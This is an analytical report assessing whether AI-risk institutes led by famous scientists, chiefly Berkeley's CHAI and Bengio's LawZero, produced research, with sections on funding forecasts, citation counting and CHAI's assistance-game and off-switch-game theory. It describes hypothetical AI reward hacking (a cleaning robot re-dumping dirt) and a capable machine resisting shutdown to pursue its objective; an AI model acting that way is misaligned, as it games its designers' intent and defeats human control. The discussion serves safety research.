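# Judging whether AI-risk institutes and laboratories led by eminent scientists produced research or mainly attention

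## The question, the cases and what would count as success

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI systems cause harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, either because people misuse them or because the systems escape human control. Few academic computer scientists worked on it until the mid-2010s. Since 2016, several scientists already well known for other work have redirected their careers to it. Some founded institutes, one turned his university laboratory towards the problem, and others left their employers. Donors, governments and students choosing a supervisor have reason to ask whether these moves produced research that makes AI safer, or mainly newspaper profiles, donations and invitations to speak.

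The question is hard because fame attracts press coverage and money whether or not research follows. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 "neolabs", independent laboratories that AI researchers set up after leaving large technology companies. The 29 raised a combined $23 billion over two years, but only slightly more than half had published any code. Only some of them state safety as an aim, but in the cases below, too, the money comes before the research. Funding a famous researcher in advance can be reasonable, since past discoveries are some guide to future ones, but the funding is not evidence that a new discovery was made.

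### The cases

To be included, a scientist had to have founded an institute, redirected a laboratory or changed employer in 2016 or later, and to have given AI risk as the reason. He also had to be eminent before the move, on the strength of a top prize, a standard textbook or exceptional citation counts. The rule relies on stated reasons because outsiders cannot check motives.

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook on AI. He launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in August 2016. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) describes the center's aim as reorienting AI research towards "provably beneficial" systems, which people can still control when the systems match or exceed human decision-making.

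Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and is the most-cited AI researcher in the world. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit. LawZero (2025) announced that it would build "Scientist AI", a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own, partly to oversee AI systems that act. Bengio (2026) gave his reason in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, writing that he had minimised his colleagues' warnings for years but could no longer do so after the release of ChatGPT.

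The report uses four other scientists for comparison. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, before 2016. The comparison concerns his later decision to move his MIT research group from physics to machine learning, especially the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave in 2022 to work at OpenAI on the theoretical foundations of AI safety.

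Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the neural network that set off the current wave of AI, and co-founded OpenAI. Omni's *Nvidia satsar 50 miljarder på AI-startup med ny teknik* credits him with three successive Test of Time awards from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He left OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), which says its only product will be a safe superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

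Some of these cases fit the rule loosely. Aaronson went to OpenAI to work on AI safety in general, not only on catastrophic risk. Hinton founded no institute or laboratory, so he is useful mainly as an example of public influence without one. SSI aims to build the technology that worries its founder, so any progress it makes could count for safety or against it. The rule also selects for fame, so the six cases reveal little about AI safety research as a whole. One advantage of selecting famous people is that their failures are public. Obscure institutes that failed would be easy to miss, and leaving them out would make the survivors look better than they deserve.

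### Output, uptake and attention

Output, uptake and attention are easy to confuse. Output is the papers, proofs, experiments and software that a group itself produces. Uptake is how other people use that output, from citing it to adopting it in a deployed system. Attention is media coverage, invitations, public appointments and policy meetings. Money is an input and does not count as any of the three.

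SSI shows that a company can attract a great deal of attention with almost no visible output. It raised $1 billion within four months of its launch, and its reported funding stood at $8 billion after the chip-maker Nvidia invested $5 billion in July 2026, according to Singh. Newspapers in several countries covered the deal. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) called the company's product "mysterious". According to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*, Sutskever has kept the work almost totally secret, and the public doesn't know the planned system's architecture, how SSI is training it or when it will be ready. Outside researchers can hardly have taken up SSI's work, because they have no access to it. SSI may still be doing excellent work that it has not disclosed.

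Xataka goes further, arguing that Nvidia would not have invested so much without reasonable certainty that the work is making progress. The inference is natural but weak. Nvidia also promised SSI access to its Vera Rubin computing platform, so it has commercial reasons to want the laboratory as a partner. Even if Nvidia's engineers saw something impressive, an investor's confidence that a system will be capable is not evidence that it will be safe.

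Academic centres blur the same lines, though less severely. In his report on CHAI's first four years, Russell lists keynote lectures, podcasts and meetings with governments, and treats the number and rank of the invitations as a sign that the AI community "is hearing the message". The invitations are some evidence of this, since the people who choose keynote speakers at technical conferences are mostly researchers. But invitations alone don't show whether anyone who heard the lectures changed their research programme. Russell defends the outreach by arguing that a solution is irrelevant if everyone ignores it, which is a good reason to give the lectures but not to count them as research results.

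Attention can still be valuable. A scientist who persuades a government to require safety tests might do more good than one who proves a theorem. But that would be a policy success, and showing it would require evidence about policy.

### A scale for research results

The number of papers is a poor measure of how far readers can rely on their results. The scale below ranks results by how extensively anyone has tested them on the AI systems that cause concern.

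| Step | What exists | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposal | A described method or research plan | A public text specific enough for a stranger to try to build the thing or to refute it |
| 2. Proof under stated assumptions | A theorem about an idealised system | The full proof, an explicit list of assumptions, and a check by readers outside the group |
| 3. Experiment on a toy system | The method at work in a small artificial setting, such as a simple game | Code or a complete description, and a comparison with simpler methods |
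| 4. Reproduced experiment on current large models | An effect in models of the kind that companies offer at the time | A separate team repeats the experiment and gets a similar result |
| 5. Use by a frontier developer | A company that trains the most capable general-purpose models applies the method in training, testing or monitoring them | The company's own technical documents or code identify the method; praise, a meeting or a job offer to one of the researchers is not enough |

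A well-known CHAI result shows why the gap between a proof and a test on real models matters. In the "off-switch game", a mathematical model from 2016, a machine that is unsure what a person wants will let that person switch it off, because it treats the decision as information about what is best. The theorem is sound, but Russell acknowledges in his report that a machine can still resist if it starts from wrong assumptions and comes to believe that it knows the person's preferences perfectly. LawZero's formal safety case for Scientist AI, covered in Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (July 2026), likewise belongs on step two as long as it rests on argument from assumptions.

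The scale has faults. Its steps don't always come in order, because companies often adopt methods that nobody has proved anything about. It also doesn't measure depth, so a theorem that changes how a generation of researchers thinks ranks below a minor filter that one company runs. Step four already includes a little uptake, because other people have to choose to repeat the work. If nobody else has repeated an experiment on a large model, it falls between steps three and four and should be recorded there. Step five is evidence that a company found a method useful, which is weaker than evidence that the method made the company's models safer.

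A rough scale chosen before seeing the figures is better than a refined one designed afterwards. An institute with dozens of papers and hundreds of talks will always have some figure that looks impressive, so a judge who picks the measure after seeing the figures can reach either verdict. An admirer would judge the institute by its number of students, and a critic by whether industry adopted its work.

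Bengio told CBS News, in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, that recent events had led LawZero to shift its research programme towards shorter-term goals that could have an effect sooner. The shift may well be sensible, because the world changed. But if an institute changes its goals and outsiders judge it only by the latest ones, they can never find that it missed a goal. The remedy is to write down each goal with its date and to keep dropped goals on the list, marked as dropped.

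The other example comes from Patriquin (2026), *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Sam Ramadori, LawZero's co-president, told Patriquin that the staff would still be opening champagne if everybody else's models became so safe that LawZero's product was barely better and found no buyers. This is an admirable statement of what LawZero cares about, but it is useless as a test of LawZero because the institute could pass without having contributed anything.

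### What the first large funder wanted

CHAI's first large funder, Open Philanthropy, had a different idea of success. The grant-maker, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre in 2016. Its published rationale is mostly about building a field. Staff expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps devote their careers to it. They thought it might also let people already committed to the subject spend more time on it and do better research, and they hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would give the subject a place in mainstream machine learning. They listed research topics the centre might pursue, such as learning human values from text and video, but did not say which would have to succeed.

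They also backed Russell himself, who seemed to them more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic they knew of. They noted his skill as a communicator and his good reputation throughout the field.

Staff had begun that year to attach numerical forecasts to grants. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* explains that they did this so they could check later how accurate their judgements had been. For CHAI, they recorded a 50% chance that two years later the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would consider it to have "a reasonably good reputation in the field".

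The spending half can at least be checked. The grant averaged about $1.1 million a year, so spending $2 million would normally have required other donors. But Russell had estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and perhaps $7 million a year later. The $2 million threshold was therefore modest, and it measured an input rather than research results.

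The reputation half of the test is worse. One favourable adviser was enough, however many disagreed, and that adviser had to judge only the centre's standing with other people, not its work. Russell had brought a good reputation with him, as the funder wrote on the same page. A test of this kind ought to catch a centre that published nothing of value for two years, but such a centre could plausibly have passed because of its founder's reputation.

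In a small field, the same people also tend to fund, advise and praise one another. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute was already supporting Russell's research with about $340,000 when Open Philanthropy made its grant, and Russell sat on the institute's advisory board. Bengio praised Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, as essential reading. Both the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy later gave money to LawZero. Most young fields have such ties, and there is nothing improper about them, but five favourable opinions from people this closely connected are weaker evidence than five from people with no connection to one another.

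In fairness to the funder, experts can recognize good work years before it gathers citations, and in 2016 AI safety had few settled benchmarks to use instead of their opinion. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, a review of Open Philanthropy's forecasting, gives an example from another grant that is closer to a usable test because the expert at least judges the work: a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think the grantee's work "very good" after two years. The test would be better still if the funder named the expert in advance, chose one from outside the circle, and asked for a written opinion on particular papers. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that past forecasters often stated their long-range predictions too loosely for anyone to judge them, and "reasonably good" is too loose even for a two-year prediction.

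The 50% forecast, taken alone, also could not show whether the funder had judged CHAI well or badly, because it would earn the same score whatever happened. Forecasters commonly grade themselves by the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability they gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 in either case, since (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² are equal. Across the 743 predictions that staff had marked true or false by March 2022, Prieto found a mean score of 0.217, slightly better than constant guessing at 50%. He also warned that the person who wrote a prediction typically scored it too.

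Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists a January 2021 renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, a figure that the funder updated in 2024. That is roughly double the earlier rate. The stated purpose was to expand research and student training, and the short public notice contains no score for the 2016 forecast. The renewal is good evidence that CHAI met Open Philanthropy's own standard, which was chiefly the growth of a field.

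There is a respectable case for this standard. Muehlhauser (2017), in *New Report on Early Field Growth*, looked at eight young fields and movements and concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for workshops, fellowships, professorships and centres, often work. A famous professor who takes up a marginal topic can also make it safe for others to publish on, and this may be the only contribution that requires fame rather than ordinary talent. CHAI pursued this effect openly, and Russell's report names "legitimacy building" as one of four goals for its work with other AI researchers.

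A field can grow without making progress. Muehlhauser's eight cases range from bioethics to cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them, and a rise in the number of cryonics conferences would not show that revival had come closer. CHAI's annual workshop grew from 30 participants in 2017 to 150 in 2020, and CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) announced about 250 invitations. A little over half of the 2020 attendees reported making significant changes to their work because of the workshop. That is more informative than a head count, but earlier guests had recommended these attendees, the changes were self-reported, and they may not have been improvements.

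So it is fair to judge a centre by its field-building, as long as the judgement rests on the research its recruits later do. That research can be rated on the same five-step scale as any other. A centre that trained twenty people whose experiments other teams have reproduced on large models has a strong claim to success, even if its own papers stopped at proofs. Its claim is weak if the people it trained then left the subject, however full its workshops were.

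### A ten-year-old centre and an eighteen-month-old one

CHAI and LawZero cannot be judged by the same test, partly because recruits need years to produce anything. CHAI opened in August 2016 and LawZero in June 2025. An American doctorate takes around five years, so a student who started when LawZero opened is still far from finishing, while CHAI's students have had time to graduate, take up posts and train students of their own. Citations and reproduction by other teams also take time.

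Comparing CHAI and LawZero at the same age is useful mainly as a warning against judging too early. At eighteen months, in early 2018, CHAI had held one workshop and had the off-switch paper and a handful of other conference papers. Hardly anyone could have foreseen its later record from that list. The comparison can also make a young centre look more productive than it is, because its first papers mostly contain ideas that its members brought with them. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the first version of the off-switch paper to November 2016, only three months after CHAI opened. LawZero had a similar head start, because Bengio began the work that led to it in the spring of 2024, according to Patriquin.

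CHAI and LawZero also started under unequal conditions. LawZero began with far more money; Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives the figure as $40 million. When CHAI opened in 2016, there were no large language models on which to test its ideas, so its researchers had little choice but to work with theorems and small simulations. LawZero opened in 2025 and could attempt an experiment on a current model in its first year.

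The same scale can apply to both CHAI and LawZero, but with different expectations. CHAI has had ten years, so it is reasonable to ask whether other teams have reproduced any of its results on large models, whether frontier developers use any of those results, and what its graduates have done. At eighteen months, it is reasonable to expect LawZero to have made claims precise enough to turn out wrong, written proofs that state their assumptions, released early experiments in a form others can repeat, and set dated goals that it has either met or openly abandoned. It would matter little if its work had not yet reached a frontier developer's systems, but rather more if that work were still only a proposal.

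Being this patient with LawZero is awkward because its founder, Bengio, told CBS News that he now expects things could go wrong earlier than he had previously thought. If he is right, an institute that needs ten years to affect deployed systems will be too late, however good its theorems are. An outside judge can fairly hold LawZero to the shorter-term goals it adopted because of his forecast, even without sharing that forecast.

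## Counting papers and citations

Institutes like to report how many papers they publish, because the number is easy to produce and sounds objective. Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report*, states that CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers between May 2022 and April 2023. The renewal grant that Good Ventures lists for the centre averages about $2.4 million a year. Dividing the annual grant by the number of papers gives a rough value-for-money figure of about $75,000 a paper, but both numbers are less reliable than they look.

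### The procedure

Citation counts depend on what the database covers. Google Scholar includes preprints, theses and workshop papers, so its counts are higher than those from Web of Science, which covers journals and selected conference proceedings. Web of Science also misses many citations in machine learning, where researchers often cite the preprint. Either database is adequate for a single institute, but a comparison between institutes requires counts taken from the same database at about the same time.

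An institute's paper count often depends more on who is considered a member than on which database is used. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) lists 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliate faculty and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, spread over several universities. An affiliate may do most of their work for another employer. A reasonable rule is to count a paper only if at least one author names the institute as an affiliation on it. That leaves the decision to the authors at the time of publication, rather than to whoever later compiles the annual report.

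Names also make papers hard to attribute, because searches mix up people who share a common name, and people with rare names publish under several versions of them. CHAI's 2023 list, for example, spells Caspar Oesterheld's surname two ways. For *Matthew*, a study of prizes and citations in the life sciences, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) dealt with this by writing customised search queries for about 2,800 scientists. It is also worth copying their decisions to remove letters, comments, reviews and editorials, and to ignore citations from any member of a paper's own author team.

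A preprint, a workshop paper and a conference paper that report the same work should count once. Papers can be dated by acceptance or by publication, as long as the same rule applies to every paper in every year. CHAI's 2023 list includes three papers for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, which met in July 2023, after the period the list covers. If the next year's list went by conference date, it would include them again.

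The next step is to sort the papers by relevance to catastrophic risk. Two people should do this separately, using a rule written in advance, and report how often they disagreed.

Shared papers need a rule for credit. If authors from three institutes write a paper together and each institute counts it as one, the field appears to have produced three papers. Fractional counting splits each paper among its authors:

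fractional count = Σ (aᵢ ÷ nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of authors on paper i, aᵢ is the number who belong to the institute, and the sum runs over all the institute's papers. CHAI's paper on beating superhuman Go programs has eleven authors, including Russell and two students who finished their doctorates at the centre that year. Counting these three gives CHAI 3/11, or 0.27 of a paper. Russell's 2022 report also describes a fourth author, Sergey Levine, as a CHAI member, which raises the share to 0.36. One of the two graduates, Adam Gleave, went to FAR.ai, an AI safety research organisation. If the database lists him under his new employer and leaves Levine out, the share falls to 0.18.

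Fractional counting is flawed because it rewards single-author work. Russell's commentary on AI weapons in *Nature* has one author, so it would earn CHAI a full point, several times the credit for the Go paper.

Citations need a different correction, because some fields cite much more than others and old papers have had longer to collect citations. The field-normalised figure for a paper is

cᵢ ÷ eᵢ

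where cᵢ is the number of citations to paper i and eᵢ is the average number for papers from the same field and year. An average paper scores 1. Suppose that a machine-learning paper has 60 citations where the average is 20, and a philosophy paper from the same year has 12 where the average is 3. The first scores 3 and the second scores 4, although the second has a fifth as many citations. An institute's score is the mean over its N papers, (1 ÷ N) × Σ (cᵢ ÷ eᵢ). To give shared papers less weight, multiply each paper's score by aᵢ ÷ nᵢ, add up the results and divide by the fractional count.

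The score depends heavily on what counts as the field. AI safety was a small subject in 2016, and a paper that is unremarkable for machine learning might be far above average for AI safety, or the reverse. One very highly cited paper can also raise an institute's mean, so it helps to give the median as well. For papers less than a year or two old, the average is so low that a few citations change the score drastically, which makes the method of little use for LawZero's recent papers.

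Comparing the six scientists by their most-cited safety papers would require citation counts taken from one database on one day, and only for papers written after each scientist's move. Even then, the comparison would favour Russell over Bengio, because CHAI's papers have had far longer to gather citations than LawZero's. It might also leave out Sutskever's secretive company.

### CHAI's list for 2022–23

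Apart from media articles, Russell's 2023 report lists 40 publications: 13 under his own name, 12 under affiliates, 4 under research fellows and 11 under graduate students. Two are repeats. The Go paper appears as both a conference paper and a preprint, and a paper on recommender systems appears under both Russell and the students. Another entry has only the words "Tom Lenaerts et al." and no title. That leaves 37 distinct papers.

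The claim of 32 student papers is hard to reconcile with the 11 in the students' section. Another seven papers, listed under Russell's name, have an author who graduated from CHAI that year or whose name also appears in the students' section, which brings the total to 18. A few others may have student authors covered by "et al.", but most of the remaining papers are by affiliates and research fellows.

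One simple way to reach 32 is to leave out the five working papers and preprints from the 37 distinct papers, although the list gives no journal or conference for one of the remaining 32 either. The match may be a coincidence, since Russell doesn't explain his figure. If the staff did count this way, the total covers everybody on the list, including Russell and the affiliates, and the word "student" is a slip. The 2022 report provides some support for this, because there Russell credited 54 papers over 18 months to "CHAI researchers" in general, or 36 a year, which is close to 32.

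Deciding which papers are relevant changes the count far more than removing duplicates does. A strict rule might keep only papers whose titles concern human control of AI, teaching AI systems what people want, or serious failures in very capable systems. Of the eight papers that pass, four are about learning goals from human feedback or behaviour. The other four are about reward hacking (a system scoring well without doing what its designers intended), the Go programs, the harms of increasingly autonomous systems, and the alignment problem.

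A looser rule would add another 13 papers with a plausible but indirect connection, such as Russell's commentary on weapons and papers on cooperation between people and machines, recommender systems, and software for imitation learning. The remaining 16 include papers on legal markets, the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the diagnosis of hepatitis B.

| Counting rule | Papers | 2021 grant per paper, one year's average |
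|---|---|---|
| Every entry except media articles | 40 | $60,000 |
| Distinct papers with a title | 37 | $65,000 |
| Distinct papers not listed as working papers or preprints | 32 | $75,000 |
| Distinct papers relevant under the loose rule | 21 | $114,000 |
| Distinct papers with an identifiable student author | 18 | $133,000 |
| Entries in the students' section only | 11 | $217,000 |
| Distinct papers relevant under the strict rule | 8 | $299,000 |
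| Strictly relevant, with an identifiable student author | 7 | $342,000 |

Other readers would classify some papers differently. A study of Twitter's ranking algorithm passes only the loose rule, but anyone who agrees with Russell's 2022 statement that social media algorithms arguably threaten political stability could count it under the strict rule. Moving three or four papers would not close the gap between 8 and 37.

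The list also needs checking against the papers themselves. It describes one student paper, *The Expertise Problem*, only as "NeurIPS 2022", but Russell writes elsewhere in the same report that the paper won an award at a safety workshop at that conference. Workshops usually review papers more lightly than the main conference does, so a judge who counts only fully reviewed papers would leave it out.

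### Why $75,000 a paper misleads

The cost figure is as doubtful as the paper count, because the grant was not CHAI's budget. A reviewer of AI safety organisations who writes under the name Larks reported that CHAI spent $1.25 million in 2021, well below plan because of the pandemic, and intended to spend about $1.75 million in 2022. Both figures are below the grant's yearly average. Dividing the planned 2022 spending by 32 papers gives about $55,000 per paper. The funder also later updated the grant amount, so the five-year average may not reflect what CHAI had available in 2022.

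CHAI also received support from Open Philanthropy through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate organisation that buys equipment and hires staff for such groups. One two-year grant of $705,000 paid for machine-learning researchers at BERI and for support to CHAI. Another, of $1,126,160, went towards a computing cluster and a part-time administrator to run it. A third, described in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships*, provided $500,000 over two years for interns' stipends, software and computing. Other donors gave to the centre too, and the US National Science Foundation funded a workshop there in October 2022. Other employers presumably paid many co-authors' salaries, so part of the cost of their joint papers never appeared in CHAI's accounts.

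The papers published in a given year also don't correspond to that year's spending. A paper published in May 2022 probably reports work from 2021 or earlier, and money spent in 2022 paid partly for papers that appeared in 2023 and 2024.

The grant was also meant to support teaching, and four CHAI students finished doctorates during the year. Dividing the yearly grant by four gives about $600,000 a doctorate, which is no more sensible than $75,000 a paper, since the same money paid for both. A centre could lower its cost per paper by no longer training beginners, or by splitting each project into three thin papers.

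A better estimate would be CHAI's total spending in the previous year, minus a stated share for teaching, divided by the fractional count of relevant papers. Even that figure would mean little without the same one for another university laboratory. It would still give the same weight to a theorem that others build on for a decade and a workshop paper that nobody reads, which is why people turn to citations.

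### How much fame adds to citations

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that well-known scientists receive more credit than obscure ones for work of the same quality, which he called the Matthew effect. If he was right, a paper with Russell's or Bengio's name on it will collect more citations than the same paper by unknown scientists. This is hard to test because famous scientists may also write better papers.

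Azoulay and colleagues avoided this difficulty by studying only papers published before their authors became more famous. They followed 424 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. The appointment is a major honour and brings a large research budget, but the money could not have improved papers that were already published.

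They then paired each paper with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not the appointment. The two papers came from the same journal and year, had about the same number of authors, and listed the two scientists in the same position. They had also gathered citations at almost the same pace up to the year before the appointment. The 3,636 pairs covered just under half of the eligible papers. The appointed scientist's new status could reasonably explain any citation gap that opened afterwards.

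The abstract of the published version of *Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) describes the appointment's effect on citations as "small and limited to a short window of time". According to MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, that version found a 12% increase. In the working paper, papers from the year just before the appointment received 24 more citations over the next ten years than the control papers, which averaged 68, a difference of about 35%. Older papers gained little or nothing.

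The same working paper also gives an apparent advantage of 12% for papers written after the appointment, when papers were paired without regard to journal. More than a third of that advantage disappeared when Azoulay and his co-authors required both papers in a pair to come from the same journal. Much of the apparent effect of a famous name is therefore due to differences between the papers, or at least between the journals that accepted them.

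It is unclear how far these results carry over to AI safety. The boost was roughly twice as large in less prestigious journals and was concentrated in papers on novel topics and papers that drew on distant fields. This suggests that people rely on the author's name when they can't easily judge the work. AI safety in 2016 was a novel topic that few people could judge, so a famous name may have counted for more there than in cell biology. But the scientists who were already most eminent gained least from the appointment, and Russell and Bengio were eminent long before they founded their organizations.

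A more serious limit is that the study measured the effect of rising from successful to very successful, not the whole advantage of a celebrity over an unknown. Azoulay and his co-authors describe an earlier study by Simcoe and Waguespack that comes closer to measuring that advantage. In proposals for internet standards, the abbreviation "et al." sometimes hid authors' names more or less at random, and people were less likely to download a proposal when it hid a prominent name. Downloads are a weaker sign of use than citations, though, because people may ignore what they download.

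As a rough guide, an institute with a famous founder could lead by 10% or even 30% in normalised citations because of the founder's name alone, but probably not by a factor of three or four. The study doesn't cover the other ways in which fame helps. Famous scientists attract money and strong students, which can improve the papers themselves.

### Reading the papers instead

The main alternative to counting is to read the work. Larks did this every year from 2016 to 2021, for donors deciding which AI safety organisations to support. He compared each organisation's output over twelve months with its budget, and its reserves with its planned spending. He briefly summarised the argument of each paper he thought important, often adding an objection.

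Larks thought CHAI produced a huge amount of research and engaged with mainstream academics better than many other organisations did. Not all of the research concerned human extinction, which was a drawback for a donor worried about that risk. His 2020 review also cited a count by Riedel and Deibel in which CHAI ranked second among organisations for citations in technical AI safety from 2016 to 2020.

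In his 2021 review he discussed twelve pieces of work from CHAI and its associates, and warned that they were only a sample of those that interested him most. The centre was then publishing about 36 papers a year, so he picked out roughly a third. Sorting the 2022–23 list by title gives 22% under the strict rule and 57% under the loose one. His figure falls between these two, though the years differ and his selection was informal.

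Reading also catches things that titles and databases miss. One of the twelve pieces was an online essay, which many citation databases would leave out. Another was a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Larks noticed that the researchers' online summary presented the work as a response to the danger that a trained system might develop goals of its own. The paper never used the usual term for this danger, and he wondered whether academic reviewers were the reason. Anyone sorting by title or keyword could easily have marked it irrelevant.

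He did not rank the organisations he read about, and his donations are a poor guide to how he would have ranked them, because they also depended on who needed money. He estimated that CHAI had around $11 million in cash and pledges by the end of 2021, about six years' worth at its planned rate of spending. That year he gave his own money to a fund that supports individual researchers, partly because many of the organisations whose research he rated highest already had enough.

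The reviewer admitted most of the limits of relying on one person's reading. He hadn't checked all the proofs, and in 2021 he told readers to assume he might have a conflict of interest with any organisation in the review. He also knew who had written each paper, so a famous name could have influenced him as easily as it influences people deciding what to cite.

Some of this is easy to fix. An evaluator could remove duplicates from the list of 37 papers, since they would distort the sample, and then draw ten at random, since an institute that chose its own ten would send its best. The evaluator could then remove the authors' names and ask two readers from outside the field's small circle of funders and advisers to place each paper on the five-step scale, though the readers might still recognise a few.

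## What Stuart Russell's Berkeley centre found

Most of CHAI's best-known papers develop the idea that a machine is safer if it does not know exactly what people want and has to learn it from them. The idea is precise enough to prove theorems about, and since 2025 researchers have tested it on problems far larger than the toy examples in the early papers. The centre's most striking experiment, on Go programs, has little to do with this idea.

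### From fixed objectives to assistance games

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". An engineer writes down an objective, and the machine pursues it as if it were complete and correct. People are bad at writing down what they want, so a machine can do well by the written objective while failing to do what they intended. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) repeats an example from Russell's textbook, in which a vacuum-cleaning robot earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again.

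A vacuum cleaner that does this is merely annoying. A far more capable machine with a wrong objective would also have a reason to stop people from interfering, because it can't achieve the objective once it is switched off. The ability to plan would be enough for this, even without a survival instinct.

Russell instead proposes three principles: the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer, it is explicitly uncertain what they prefer, and it treats their behaviour as evidence of their preferences.

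In their 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors turned these principles into a mathematical game, which later papers usually call an assistance game. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers from a person's behaviour what rewards they are pursuing. They saw two flaws in using the older method to align a robot with its user. First, the robot could adopt the user's goals as its own. If it sees a woman make coffee every morning, it should learn that she wants coffee, not pursue coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that she acts as if the robot weren't there, when she might do better to teach it.

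The game has two players, a human H and a robot R, and these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability that state s′ follows when the two act in state s
- Θ, the possible values of θ, a parameter that describes what the human wants
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which is the same for both players
- P₀(s₀, θ), the probabilities of each starting state and each value of θ
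- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight

The starting state and the reward parameter θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. In each round, both players see the current state, act, and see what the other did. They look for the pair of strategies that maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ). The robot therefore tries to maximize a reward it can't see, and it can learn about θ only by watching the human.

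An example from the paper shows why teaching matters. A robot helps a woman make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ. She first makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot starts out treating all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. If the robot expects her to work this way, it learns from two paperclips only that θ is above 0.5, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, it concludes that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on the items she makes herself but gains 3.2 on the ones the robot makes.

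Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that demonstrating a task the way an expert would do it alone is in general not the best strategy. They also proved that the two-player game reduces to a planning problem for one decision-maker with incomplete information, which makes it exponentially easier than usual for cooperative games of this type, though still hard. The theorems are on step two of the scale, and a small simulation of a navigating robot reaches step three.

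CHAI deserves only part of the credit for the framework. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their co-authors released the paper describing it in June 2016, two months before the centre opened. Fern and colleagues had published a related model in 2014, in which a digital assistant infers a human's hidden goal. That model treated the human as part of the environment, so it could not represent the human's reasons for teaching the assistant.

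### The off-switch game

The best-known application of the framework, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), concerns shutdown. It models a robot with a plan worth U to a human. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. Carrying out the plan yields U and switching off yields 0, whoever decides. The robot aims for the best result for the human but doesn't know U.

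If she knows U and is rational, she allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0). The robot has to choose before it knows U, so it compares averages. Without her help it can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off, and the better of these is max(E[U], 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Taking averages preserves both inequalities, so

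E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative.

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting yields an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because she blocks the plan when it is bad.

If she decides wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, then waiting yields 7(1 − e) − 6e, which is 7 − 13e. This is better than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so a robot this unsure should defer even to someone whose judgement is only slightly better than a coin toss.

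The paper uses a more realistic model of error, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the plan proceed, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of having a person at the switch whose decision depends on U. This benefit grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow her interests. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if it were switched off at random.

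Deferring isn't always right, even in this model. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

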